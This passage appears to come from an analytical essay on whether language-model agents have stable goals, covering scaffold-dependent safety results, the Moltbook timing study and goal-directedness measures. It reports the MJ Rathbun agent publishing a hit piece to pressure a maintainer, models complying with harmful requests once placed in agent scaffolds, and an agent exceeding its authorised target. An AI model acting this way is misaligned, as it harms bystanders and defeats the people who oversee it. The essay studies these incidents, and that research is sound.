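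Some of the evidence that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite is more about ability than aims. In one experiment, a model with tools got 27.3% on questions involving dates, while a similar model without them got 3.9%. The model with tools can do more, but it could still have the same tendencies. The cases in which models refused a harmful request in chat but carried it out as agents are more relevant to aims. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that whether scaffold-generalization holds is an open empirical question, that nobody knows how large the gap usually is, and that questionnaires may work for narrow risks in chat. They suggest checking a safety test on models deliberately trained to misbehave, to see whether it detects them across several scaffolds.

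A more radical view, raised in online discussion among alignment researchers, is that a model is neither aligned nor misaligned until someone specifies how it connects to the world, whether through tools or through a person who acts on its output. Once that is specified, we can ask how well the written goal matches what people value and how well the system's effects match that goal. On ARC-AGI-3, the written goal was to win a game. If an operator gives the same weights a prompt about invoices and access to a company's files, both answers may change.

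The usual reply is that written goals are incomplete and that training affects how a model fills the gaps. Experiments can test whether the same weights fill them in much the same way in most scaffolds. If they do, it makes sense to ask how well aligned the model is.

### Do tendencies carry over between scaffolds?

Suppose researchers measure how often some unwanted behaviour *y* occurs for several models *m* in several scaffolds *h*, and divide each result into four parts:

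$$y_{mh} = \mu + a_m + b_h + c_{mh}$$

Here μ is the overall average, *a<sub>m</sub>* is what the model adds in every scaffold, *b<sub>h</sub>* is what the scaffold adds to every model, and *c<sub>mh</sub>* is the effect specific to that pair of model and scaffold. If tendencies carry over between scaffolds, the differences in *a<sub>m</sub>* are large and *c<sub>mh</sub>* is small, so a test in one scaffold predicts which model will behave best in another.

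The best evidence that a model's tendencies carry over between scaffolds comes from *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026). Gringras gave six models the same safety questions directly and through three scaffolds, and scored about 60,000 answers. Two scaffolds changed the average score by less than one percentage point: one had the model alternate between reasoning and acting, and the other had several instances work together. The third split each question among several calls to the model, often dropping the multiple-choice options, and lowered the average by 7.3 points. Gringras also found that switching from multiple-choice to open answers can by itself shift scores by 5 to 20 points, so the drop may reflect the change in question format more than a change in the models' tendencies.

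Some individual values of *c<sub>mh</sub>* are much larger than these averages. On questions that test whether a model flatters the user, splitting the question lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The questions also called for answers rather than actions with consequences, so they are a mild test of carry-over.

Tests of agents with tools show bigger effects. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on plainly harmful requests. The model complied with 2% of them without a scaffold, 20% in ChemToolAgent and 24% in Biomni. In a third scaffold, STELLA, compliance stayed at about 2%. *HarnessRisk* (2026) found that changing the scaffold could make the same model more than four times less safe. It also changed how the models ranked, with GLM-5.2 safest in one scaffold and MiniMax M3 safest in two others. Only *c<sub>mh</sub>*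 can change the ranking, because *b<sub>h</sub>* shifts all models equally.

The weights still affect behaviour when the scaffold is fixed. In *V³AST-Bench* (2026), Qwen3.8-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol ran in the same scaffold and each completed 97.2% of ordinary coding tasks, but their rates of unsafe outcomes differed by 39.3 points. Because the scaffold was the same, the difference must come from the models, most plausibly from their post-training. *GPT-6 Astra* reports a similar contrast between two models, though the evidence is a single test by OpenAI, which sells both. When a task was difficult or impossible, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did.

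Models therefore seem to have tendencies of their own, but results in one scaffold don't reliably predict results in another. *Boiling the Frog* (2026) accordingly treats safety as a property of a model, a scaffold and an environment together. Most of these results concern whether agents obey harmful requests or are vulnerable to attacks. Obeying a malicious instruction doesn't show that an agent has a goal of its own, so the results are only indirect evidence about the classical predictions on shutdown and resources.

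### Whether the parts add up to one agent

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, question whether there is a stable agent to which such predictions could apply. They argue that observers must be able to tell an agent apart from its surroundings (identifiability), that it must remain the same agent during a run (continuity) and from one run to the next (persistence), and that its descriptions and actions must not contradict each other (consistency).

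Language models make all four hard to meet. They keep no record from one call to the next, they may answer the same prompt differently because they sample their output at random, and a small change in wording can change the result. They also get information about the world only as text, which may leave things out. Perrier and Bennett don't think adding memory solves this, since the model reads the saved text as more input. If two agents share a model and part of a memory store, it is unclear whether they are separate agents or two views of one system. Tools leave a log of what happened, but the same instruction may produce a different command in another context.

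People and companies also change, but Perrier and Bennett defend holding agents to a stricter standard. They argue that a person persists however others describe them, and a company persists through stable legal practices, whereas rewording a prompt can change what a language-model agent is. They accept that how much this matters in practice is largely an empirical question, and that it may matter little when the stakes are low. They also expect that an agent with a more rigid identity will be less versatile.

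Astra's results support part of their case, because the system's continuity did depend on its scaffold. But with the Adapter it had enough continuity to pursue one goal through almost every game. The games didn't test the stronger kind of continuity, persistence from one run to the next. The classical theory may require a lasting goal rather than a stable self, since Bostrom suggests that final values identify an agent better than memories do.

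### Goal, search, memory and replacement in the games

ARC Prize told Astra in the prompt to win, and the designers had already decided what counted as winning. Astra had to infer this from the grid, which is a real achievement, but it didn't have to choose a final goal of its own. The games had the same goal in both scaffolds, so we can't tell from the comparison whether a scaffold can change an agent's aims.

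Neither scaffold generated alternative plans and compared them, so the search for good moves took place in the model's reasoning and notes. In a third scaffold, PRO-LONG, Astra could also run code. For a game with a maze and guards, it wrote one program to find routes and another to predict the guards' patrols. Part of the search then ran outside the model, in programs it had written. ARC Prize describes such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

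The weights stayed the same throughout. One scaffold also carried visible notes from move to move, while the other carried hidden reasoning and summaries. *ARC-AGI-3* had predicted that the best general ideas from scaffolds would end up behind the provider's interface. As this happens, a customer who buys "the model" also buys part of a scaffold, and it becomes harder to tell whether a test has measured the model or the scaffold.

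Replacing the scaffold changed Astra's score by 36 points at maximum effort, and replacing Sol with Astra in the Standard harness changed the score by 55 points. Operators can also switch the model while keeping an agent's files, as happened with an agent called MJ Rathbun in early 2026. To learn about aims, researchers would have to give one model the same long-term goal in several scaffolds and see whether it protects that goal in each. If the model protected the goal only in scaffolds that preserved its earlier reasoning, the classical prediction would hold for the model and scaffold together but not for the weights alone.

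## MJ Rathbun and Moltbook, where human influence was hard to see

ARC Prize chose the scaffolds it tested and knew that nobody was helping Astra between moves. People who come across an agent on the open internet usually don't know which model it runs on, what its instructions are, or whether someone is typing new ones. This uncertainty affected two episodes in early 2026 that involved a scaffold called OpenClaw: a coding agent's public attack on a programmer, and the sudden fame of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

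### How OpenClaw works

OpenClaw, which the programmer Peter Steinberger launched in November 2025, is open-source agent software that runs continuously on a user's computer or a rented server. A scheduler called the heartbeat wakes the agent at regular intervals, by default every 30 minutes (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026, *Form Without Function*), to work through a checklist. Users can give the agent its own accounts, for example on the code-sharing site GitHub, so it can publish while they are asleep.

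The rest comes from text files. MEMORY.md holds a condensed history, and SOUL.md describes the persona, including its values and limits. The scaffold adds them to the model's input when a session starts. Lewis (2026) points out in *Autoreflection* that any language model can run on the same files. As in Smallville, anyone with access can read the persona, but an OpenClaw agent may also have permission to edit its own, and the default SOUL.md includes an invitation to do so.

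### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

An OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun looked for bugs in scientific software and submitted fixes on GitHub. In February 2026 it proposed a change to Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's maintainers, rejected the change. The agent then published a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking him. In his own series of blog posts, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh describes the agent's post as an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code. The agent later published an apology but left the attack online.

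GitHub's records show that the agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. It published the attack 8 hours into this 59-hour stretch and the apology later in the same stretch.

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. They had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, schedule its own work and keep a blog. They rotated models from several companies so that no company could see everything the agent was doing. After that, by the operator's account, they mostly sent replies of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on its code, they usually answered "you respond, dont ask me".

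The operator said they had neither ordered the attack nor read it before publication. One sentence of their statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the context suggests that a "not" is missing. When the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator told it only to act more professionally. The operator kept the agent running for six days after the attack and did not explain why. After Shambaugh asked them to shut it down, its GitHub account became inactive.

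### Who was behind the post?

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without anyone directing or approving it, and a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it. He gives a 5% chance that a human posing as an agent wrote the post or prompted a chatbot to write it.

There is strong evidence that MJ Rathbun was not a human posing as an agent. It researched Shambaugh and published posts of about 1,000 words faster than a person could have done by hand. Its prose read like a language model's, while the operator's statement had spelling mistakes and a different kind of apostrophe. On the other side, Shambaugh notes that no such attack had happened before. He also says a study found that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook. This misdescribes the study, which classified accounts rather than activity and counted real agents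 as "human-influenced" if their operators seemed to be prompting them.

Much of this evidence doesn't show whether the operator directed the attack, because an agent that writes quickly and works all night could still be following an order sent in one private message. Shambaugh has other reasons to think it more likely that the agent acted on its own. Nobody had much reason to expect the post to go viral, and a troll would probably not have let the agent apologise and then leave other people alone. The agent also wrote on GitHub that its operator had not told it to stop arguing with maintainers until after the incident. Shambaugh gives this comment little weight because the agent also seems to claim in it that it deployed itself.

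The operator's statement is the most direct evidence, but the operator is anonymous, has a motive to play down their role, and could have invented both the statement and the persona file. Someone also created a cryptocurrency named after the agent within two hours of the story spreading, which suggests a possible profit motive, though Shambaugh suspects unconnected opportunists. The 75% estimate is reasonable, but a log of the operator's messages could overturn it.

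Shambaugh gives two versions of the autonomous explanation. In one, the operator wrote a combative persona in SOUL.md, and the attack was a predictable result. In the other, the agent gradually made the file more combative through its own edits.

Rathbun's SOUL.md was unusual mainly because it left out the default instructions to be careful with anything public and, when in doubt, to ask before acting externally. Those instructions appear in the default file from a slightly later release, which *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces. Rathbun's file calls the agent a "scientific programming God" and tells it to champion free speech and not to stand down when it is right. It contains none of the tricks people use to get round a model's safety training.

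Spelling mistakes such as "Your a" and "ammendment" suggest that a person wrote parts of the file. The file also required the agent to tell its user about any changes. But many lines read like a language model's writing, and the agent had spent time on Moltbook, where it could have picked up language from other agents. The operator said they did not know when the lines about free speech and not standing down had appeared, yet the free-speech line contains the misspelt "ammendment", so it is evidence for both accounts. Shambaugh suspects that the operator wrote several lines and the agent added others. Earlier versions of the file could settle the question.

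If the agent did rewrite its own persona, this would count against the classical prediction that agents protect their goals from change. But its goal of getting code accepted may have stayed the same while its manner changed.

The attack looks like the behaviour the classical theory predicts, since it put pressure on a person who was blocking the agent's goal. But a model playing a character who never stands down might have written the same post even if the post could not help achieve that goal. One way to tell these explanations apart would be to rerun the agent with input clearly showing that attacking the maintainer could not affect the decision. A planner would then have no reason to attack, but a model acting out the persona might still do so.

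### What stayed when the model changed

The operator rotated between models, which makes it hard to say what "the agent" was. The model that wrote the attack may not have been the one that wrote the rejected code. A company examining its own model's outputs would have seen only part of the agent's activity, as the operator intended. Readers saw one agent because the name, accounts and blog stayed the same, and each new model received the same files.

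Under Bostrom's test of final values, the persona file is a better candidate for the agent than any of the models. But if the agent was editing the file, the values in it may have changed too. The most stable parts of the system would then have been the accounts and the operator's schedule, and neither is much like a mind with a goal.

Wilson and colleagues tested how much each part contributes by running 13 OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week. One had the default settings. In each of the others they changed the persona file, the model, or the file of operating rules and memory settings. The average length of a post or comment varied as follows:

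| What differed between the four agents | Shortest average | Longest average |
|---|---|---|
| Persona file | 9 words | 261 words |
| Model | 96 words | 216 words |
| Operating rules and memory | 66 words | 93 words |

The persona file had the widest effect, and the model had a smaller but substantial one. But the agent with the shortest posts had been told to speak rarely, so the first row partly measures whether it followed that instruction. Each setting had only one agent, and the researchers measured style and choice of forum, not aims. They didn't give the agents permission to edit SOUL.md, so the experiment can't show whether self-editing produces a combative persona. The results do make it plausible that Rathbun's file would have affected whichever model was running.

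### Moltbook and the timing of posts

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a forum where only AI agents could post. Within days its agents seemed to be debating their own consciousness, founding a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism and publishing manifestos against humanity. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to find out how much of this came from people.

Security researchers found Moltbook's database open to anyone, and its claimed 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 human accounts. Journalists found that a person could post directly as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several famous screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on the site. Even genuine posts reached the public only after people had picked out the strangest. The site received nearly 43,000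 posts on 31 January, so if one in 10,000 read like a call to revolt, there would have been about four that day.

Li's method relies on the heartbeat. An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at fairly even intervals, while a person who prompts it whenever they like should make the intervals uneven. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation:

$$\text{CoV} = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the intervals between posts}}{\text{mean interval}}$$

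Intervals of 3, 5, 3 and 5 hours have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, so the coefficient of variation (CoV) is 0.25. Intervals of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same mean but a CoV of 1.3. Li treated values below 0.5 as autonomous, values above 1 as human-influenced, and those in between as unclear.

Of 55,932 authors, 9,838 had posted at least five times, which was enough to classify them. About 15.3% of these looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced, and 29.9% were unclear. Li then looked for the first post on each of six topics that had made Moltbook famous, and compared how common each topic was before and after a shutdown in early February:

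| Topic | Timing of first author | Fall in share after restart | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Probably human |
| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
| Hostility to humans | Unclear | 7.2-fold | Probably human |
| Talk of "my human" | Not classifiable | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the site |
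| Secret languages | Not classifiable | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

Li concludes that people were responsible for most of the dramatic content, and stresses that no topic began with a clearly autonomous agent. But only four of the agents that started topics could be classified, and only 15.3% of agents were autonomous. Four agents picked at random would include no autonomous one about half the time (0.847<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.51).

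The falls after the restart are also ambiguous. Li attributes talk of "my human" to the site's instructions, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with. Yet this topic fell more than three of the four topics that Li attributes to people did, so a topic can fall sharply even if people weren't prompting it.

### Does timing reveal a human?

Uneven timing can have other causes. An agent may wake on schedule and decide not to post. If it posts with probability *q* each time it wakes, independently of what it did before, the number of wakings from one post to the next has a mean of 1/*q* and a standard deviation of √(1 − *q*)/*q*. The CoV is therefore

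$$\text{CoV} = \sqrt{1-q}$$

An agent that posts half the time has a coefficient of variation (CoV) of about 0.71. Li's method would classify it as unclear even if nobody had intervened since installation. Lewis lists other causes of irregular posting: mentions by other agents, limits on the site's traffic, a laptop that shuts down, or a user who runs out of credit with the model's provider.

The shutdown is another likely cause. Li describes removing only intervals of less than a second, so the gap seems to count as an interval between posts. Suppose an agent posts exactly every four hours for two days, stops for 44 hours, and then resumes the same schedule for two more days. Its 25 intervals have a mean of 5.6 hours and a standard deviation of 7.8 hours, for a CoV of 1.4. The method would classify this regular agent as human-influenced.

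Li checked the timing measure against two other signs of human involvement: the content of the posts, such as advertising, and the X accounts that owned the agents. Neither was associated with timing (the strength of association was 0.04 in both cases, on a scale from 0 to 1). Li takes this to mean that the measures capture different kinds of influence. That is possible, since an operator can schedule advertisements, but we would also expect this result if timing were a poor measure of human influence. In a separate analysis, irregular posters gathered in clusters of spam and promotion, which gives the timing measure some support. However, Li had no accounts known to be autonomous or human-prompted on which to test the method.

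Most of the validation therefore rests on the shutdown. After a security breach, the site went offline for 44 hours, according to Li, and reset every agent's login. In the first six hours after it reopened, 87.7% of the authors who posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li interprets this as human-operated agents returning first. But a person had to restore each login, so an early return shows that the operator was paying attention, and an attentive operator might still leave the agent alone once it was running. The shutdown also left a long gap in the records of authors who posted both before and after it, which by itself makes their timing look irregular.

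Li also reports an apparently opposite result, that 47.9% of authors active from 3 to 6 February looked autonomous. Li's explanation is that scheduled agents needed no manual reconfiguration and resumed before human operators returned. This explanation contradicts the account of the login reset. If both patterns count as support, the shutdown is a weak test.

The dates of the shutdown are also uncertain. Li states that it lasted 44 hours, but the start and end times in the methods section are about 68 hours apart. A start one day later, on 1 February, would give 44 hours. With either start date, the site should have been offline throughout 2 February, but Li counts 101 comments from four accounts that day, and Lewis quotes a post from the same date. Li wrote the paper in under three weeks with heavy use of AI tools and warns that errors may remain.

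Regular timing is better evidence, since few people would post at exact intervals day and night for a week. But it shows only that a program triggered the posts. If an operator writes "promote my coin" in the instructions and sets the agent to post every four hours, the timing will be regular even though the aim is the operator's. The four accounts that wrote about a third of the comments in Li's initial data were plainly automated, and Li thinks people were using them to manipulate the site.

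### What later studies found

Later research has found better evidence of automation. Lewis studied an agent called eudaemon_0, which posted 6,224 comments in eleven days. Two of them, each over 700 characters, appeared less than a thousandth of a second apart. Lewis says such patterns rule out human puppeteers. They show that a person wasn't typing each comment, but a person could still have chosen the topic or told the agent what to argue.

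The time of day when agents were active is also hard to interpret. In *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) cite a finding that activity peaked during business hours in North America and Europe, and take this as a sign that people triggered many posts. But agents on office laptops might show the same pattern even if no one prompted them, because their owners close the lids at night. Shambaugh tried a similar analysis on MJ Rathbun and thought the pattern mostly reflected when American users were awake, since much of the agent's activity was a response to them.

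Other studies suggest that individual operators' prompts were only one kind of human influence. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents regularly downloaded a checklist from Moltbook's server and followed it. When the site's owners redesigned the checklist in March, the number of daily posts halved. Agents mostly ignored general advice, such as to upvote good posts, until it became a step in the checklist. A single edit by the site's owners could therefore change the behavior of thousands of agents, even if no operator prompted them.

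Influence could also pass from one agent to another. Lewis traces the spread of *isnād*, the Islamic practice of checking the chain of people who passed on a saying. A Muslim household in Singapore had set up an assistant called AI-Noon with religious material, and it explained the idea to other agents. Soon eudaemon_0 was using it to discuss computer security. Other agents later mentioned it in more than 4,600 posts and comments, over two-thirds of which named neither AI-Noon nor eudaemon_0. One household's choice had affected the site's vocabulary, and nobody needed to prompt the later posts. This makes it more plausible that MJ Rathbun picked up some of its persona on Moltbook, but doesn't show that it did.

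The agents' stated personas explain less of what they post than one might expect. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' posts with their profile descriptions. It set a similarity threshold that only 5% of randomly matched posts and profiles would pass, and just 5.8% of real posts and 11% of comments passed it. The match also weakened over an agent's first week. This seems to conflict with the strong effect that Wilson and colleagues found, but a public profile is not the same as a SOUL.md file, and a persona may affect how an agent writes more than what it writes about.

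*Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), a study of claims about identity on Moltbook, leaves the question of authorship open. It did not check whether all the accounts were non-human, and it limits its conclusions to the text.

### Four questions with missing records

MJ Rathbun's task came from its operator, but its combative manner may have come from the operator, the agent's own edits or other agents' posts. On Moltbook, agents' goals came from operators, persona files and the site's checklist. Someone who sees only the published posts can't tell which of these sources an aim or manner came from, even if they know that a program triggered a post.

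A model almost certainly researched and wrote the attack on Shambaugh. If the operator approved a draft, a person also helped decide what was published. On Moltbook, people outside the site did much to determine which posts the public saw by sharing screenshots, and their choices could make the agents look rebellious even if they wrote none of the posts themselves.

MJ Rathbun kept the same files, accounts and schedule when its underlying model changed. One of its last posts was called *My Internals – Before The Lights Go Out*, so its input probably mentioned the coming shutdown. Shambaugh reports no attempt to avoid it. Classical theory predicts that an agent with an open-ended task, such as MJ Rathbun's task of fixing software, will try to preserve itself, so this is slight evidence against that prediction. The evidence would be stronger if we knew that the agent had written the post itself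 and had some way to avoid the shutdown. On Moltbook, 474 of the 629 authors that Li had first classified as autonomous posted nothing in the later part of the study, probably because their operators had lost interest.

Researchers could investigate the attack by varying the model and the SOUL.md file separately. They could give several models the same rejection, with either Rathbun's file or the default, and run each combination many times in a closed environment with no operator replying. If attacks occurred mainly with Rathbun's file, whichever model was used, the persona would be the best explanation. If they occurred mainly with one model, whichever file it had, that model's training would be the best explanation. If they almost never happened, a human instruction would become more likely, although the original attack could still have been a rare accident.

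## The block-building tests and the measurement of goal-directedness

In a laboratory, researchers can give a model a simple goal, record every step, and measure how far the goal explains what the model does. They can also repeat the test, which they can't do with MJ Rathbun's week on GitHub. Of the two measures they have proposed, one compares a model's results with what its abilities should allow, and the other compares its choices with those of a goal-seeker that makes mistakes. They designed both for a single decision-maker, so a composite system and the model inside it can get different scores.

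### Towers of blocks

Everitt and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses its abilities towards the goal it is given. They tested models in a text-only world with three to five blocks on a table. The model writes one command at a time, such as to pick up block a or stack it on block b, and a program replies with the result. There were four main tasks:

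| Task | What the model must do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Build the highest possible tower from two blocks of unknown height | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive Effort | Divide blocks of known height between two towers, on paper | Listing, evaluating and choosing arrangements |
| Plan and Execute | Divide blocks of known height and build the towers | As above, plus building to a given plan |
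| Combined Task | Measure the blocks, divide them and build the towers | All of these |

In the last three tasks, the best division is the one that makes the shorter tower as tall as possible. A model can measure a block any number of times, but each reading contains a random error, so it has to average several readings to get an accurate height. During building, the program sometimes carries out a different command from the one the model gave, or interrupts with an irrelevant passage from an encyclopedia.

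Everitt and colleagues then simulate how well each model would do if it used its abilities fully. For the Combined Task, the simulation gives each block an estimated height with an error taken from the model's own record of estimating heights. It considers as many arrangements as the model managed to list when listing was the whole task, adds the model's usual errors in evaluating them, and takes the one that looks best. Finally, it adds the model's usual slips in choosing and building. The average over many rounds is the result the model should be able to achieve, and the score is

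$$GD = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{actual}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{able}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}$$

Here *R* is the result, such as the height of the lower tower. *R*<sub>actual</sub> is what the model achieved, *R*<sub>able</sub> is the simulated result, and *R*<sub>random</sub> is the result of picking an arrangement at random. A score of 1 means the model used its abilities fully, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

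In one published run, the blocks were 9.35, 7.91 and 6.39 cm high. There are three ways to divide them into two towers, and the lower tower is always the block that stands alone, so a random choice gives a lower tower of 7.88 cm on average. If a model's abilities predict 9.20 cm and it achieves 8.90 cm, its score is (8.90 − 7.88) / (9.20 − 7.88) ≈ 0.77. A less capable model whose abilities predict only 8.50 cm, and that achieves this height, would score 1 even though its lower tower is shorter.

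### What the models did

No model scored 1 on Information Gathering or the Combined Task, partly because the models measured the blocks less carefully when finding the heights was only a step towards another task. In one run of the Combined Task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, then built a poor tower without doing so.

Plan and Execute shows how the score differs from performance. No model did the task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high because they built just as well during the full task as when they only had to build. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built almost perfectly from a given plan but did no better than the others on the full task, so they scored lower.

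The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Everitt and colleagues take this as a sign that goal-directedness is a property of the model and depends little on the task. This is reasonable within the block world, but they tested models without elaborate scaffolds. Changing the scaffold can change how models rank, as *HarnessRisk* found for safety.

Everitt and colleagues published the scores as a chart. *GDM paper*, a short online critique, puts Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 above 95% and GPT-4 above 70%. It calls the test mostly saturated, meaning that scores are already too close to the maximum to show whether a later model is more goal-directed. Everitt and colleagues instead emphasise that most models fall short of full goal-directedness. Harder tasks would help, but the method works only when a task splits cleanly into subtasks whose results predict the result of the whole,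 and few office jobs split this way.

Everitt and colleagues also tried changing the system prompt. On Information Gathering, telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, especially with five blocks. But even with encouragement, the model performed far below what its abilities predicted.

These models were old by late 2026, and nobody seems to have published a rerun of the block tests on newer ones. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) ran the nearest later experiment, reported in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They gave seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, four kinds of writing task, from essays to translations, with and without an appeal to make an effort. Other models judged pairs of outputs without knowing how the prompts differed. The appeal improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations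 of model and task, and the encouraged version won about 77% of the comparisons that were not ties. The encouraged outputs were also longer in three of the four tasks, which may have influenced the judges. Still, newer models evidently don't always do their best unless asked. The experiment had no separate measure of the models' abilities, so it doesn't show how close they came to their best.

### Comparing choices with a noisy goal-seeker

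*Measuring Goal-Directedness*, by MacDermott and colleagues, starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may credit a system with goals when doing so helps to predict what it does. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), gives a number, whereas Kenton and colleagues' causal test gives only a yes or no answer.

To calculate it, a researcher first names a utility function *U* and imagines a noisy maximiser, an agent that prefers options with higher utility but doesn't always choose them. For a single decision, the chance that it picks option *d* in situation *s* is

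$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s]\big)}{\sum_{d'} \exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d', s]\big)}$$

The number β determines how reliably it maximises. At 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it takes the best option almost every time. This form has the highest entropy, or randomness, of any rule that achieves the same average utility, so it assumes nothing about the agent beyond how well it does. If the real system follows policy π and has *k* options at each decision, its score is

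$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t} \left(\ln \pi_\beta(d_t \mid s_t) - \ln \tfrac{1}{k}\right)\right]$$

The first logarithm measures how well the noisy maximiser predicts the system's choice, and the second measures how well random guessing predicts it. The score is the difference between them, summed over all decisions *t*, using the β that predicts best. It is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

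MacDermott and colleagues use the example of a mouse that can go towards some cheese or away from it. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best-fitting maximiser does too, and the average logarithm of its predictions is −0.50. The average for a coin flip is −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes to the cheese gets the maximum score for two options, ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

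The score measures evidence, so it depends on the task as well as the system. Its maximum rises with the number of decisions and options, so a player can score higher in a long game than in a short one while being equally single-minded in both. An easy goal lowers the score. In one experiment by MacDermott and colleagues, an agent had to reach a goal area in a grid while avoiding a cliff. As they enlarged the area, the perfect agent's score fell, because more ways of moving would have succeeded.

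The choice of variables matters even more. Given a flexible enough utility function, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for pursuing its own actions. This is the same problem as with the bottle cap, and it means that scoring a language model on the text it produces would reveal little. The utility function has to be about a later outcome, such as whether the tests pass. A system may also get a misleadingly low score because it is strongly directed at something nobody thought to measure.

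Measuring goal-directedness this way also requires running different policies in the same environment, which rules out most incidents on the open internet. The calculation may be impractical for large systems, and MacDermott and colleagues tried it only on small grids. A score also describes behaviour only in the situations tested, so in Hubinger and colleagues' mazes with red doors it would not distinguish an agent seeking doors from one seeking red objects.

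### One record, two scores

Suppose that a model has to choose between two actions, and one of them serves the user's goal. It picks the right one half the time, regardless of the situation. For two actions and a constant success rate *p*, the formula reduces to

$$\text{MEG} = \ln 2 + p \ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

which is ln 2 minus the entropy of the choice. At *p* = 0.5 the score is 0. Nothing in the model's choices suggests that it is pursuing the goal.

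Now suppose that a person checks each output, rejects it if it is wrong, and asks again up to three times. The person gives no hints, and each attempt is independent. The system fails only if all four attempts fail:

| Retries allowed | Final action is right | MEG in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 75% | 0.13 |
| 2 | 87.5% | 0.32 |
| 3 | 93.75% | 0.46 |

With three retries, the model and the person together score 0.46 nats, about two-thirds of the maximum. The model itself has not changed.

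Both scores can come from the same log. In a typical set of 16 tasks, the model would get 8 right on the first attempt, 4 on the second, 2 on the third and 1 on the fourth, and would fail the last task on all four attempts. That makes 30 outputs, of which 15 are right, so the model looks random. But only the final output for each task is kept, and 15 of those 16 are right. Someone who sees only those 16 has good evidence that the system is goal-directed, but can't tell that the model's answers were random. The person accepted every right answer and rejected every wrong one while retries remained, and would score the full 0.69 nats for each of those decisions.

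The composite is goal-directed here in the sense that the goal predicts its actions, so the score of 0.46 matters to anyone affected by those actions. But the score describes the composite, and it would be a mistake to attribute it to the model alone and expect the model to behave the same way once nobody is checking.

### How to test a composite system

The example suggests a procedure for testing any system of this kind:

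1. Fix the boundary. Before the test, state which parts count as the system, and state the goal in terms of outcomes.
2. Log every output, including the discarded ones, along with who or what discarded them.
3. Test each part alone.
4. Replace the parts, first one at a time and then together.

For the invoice agent, a researcher might draw the boundary around the model and scaffold but leave the developer outside it. The developer's rejections then count as part of the environment. If the boundary includes the developer, the rejections are part of the system, and the same session produces a different score. Neither boundary is wrong, but the researcher has to choose one before seeing the results, because choosing afterward can determine the conclusion.

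When the parts are tested alone, the model should run without retries, and the person should judge a known mixture of right and wrong outputs, preferably without knowing the proportions. Otherwise, a careless checker could seem accurate only because the model is usually right. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) similarly gives web agents subgoals written by people and checks how well they carry them out. Because the plan is known to be good, any remaining failures must come from execution.

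The results for separate parts also predict how well the whole should perform, which extends Everitt and colleagues' idea from one model to a team. If a model is right half the time and a perfect checker allows it three retries, together they should reach 93.75%. If they reach only 85%, the corresponding score is (85 − 50) / (93.75 − 50) = 0.8. The checker may have become less accurate over time, or the model may have repeated its mistakes, so that its attempts were not independent. The log of discarded outputs would help to distinguish these explanations.

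Replacing the parts shows which of them the goal depends on. In the two-action example, the results would be:

| What chooses the action | What the checker does | Final action is right | MEG in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original model | Rejects wrong outputs | 93.75% | 0.46 |
| A coin | Rejects wrong outputs | 93.75% | 0.46 |
| The original model | Accepts everything | 50% | 0 |
| A model that is always right | Accepts everything | 100% | 0.69 |
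| The original model | Rejects right outputs | 6.25% | 0.46 |

Replacing the model with a coin leaves the system's goal-directedness unchanged, while removing the checks eliminates it, so the goal in this system came from the person. The fourth row shows that another system, with a goal-directed model and no checks, could do even better. The last row shows that a system that reliably avoids a goal scores as high as one that reliably reaches it, because neither result is likely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that anyone who dislikes this quirk can give a negative score to systems that do worse than chance.

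### When a lack of ability looks like a lack of interest

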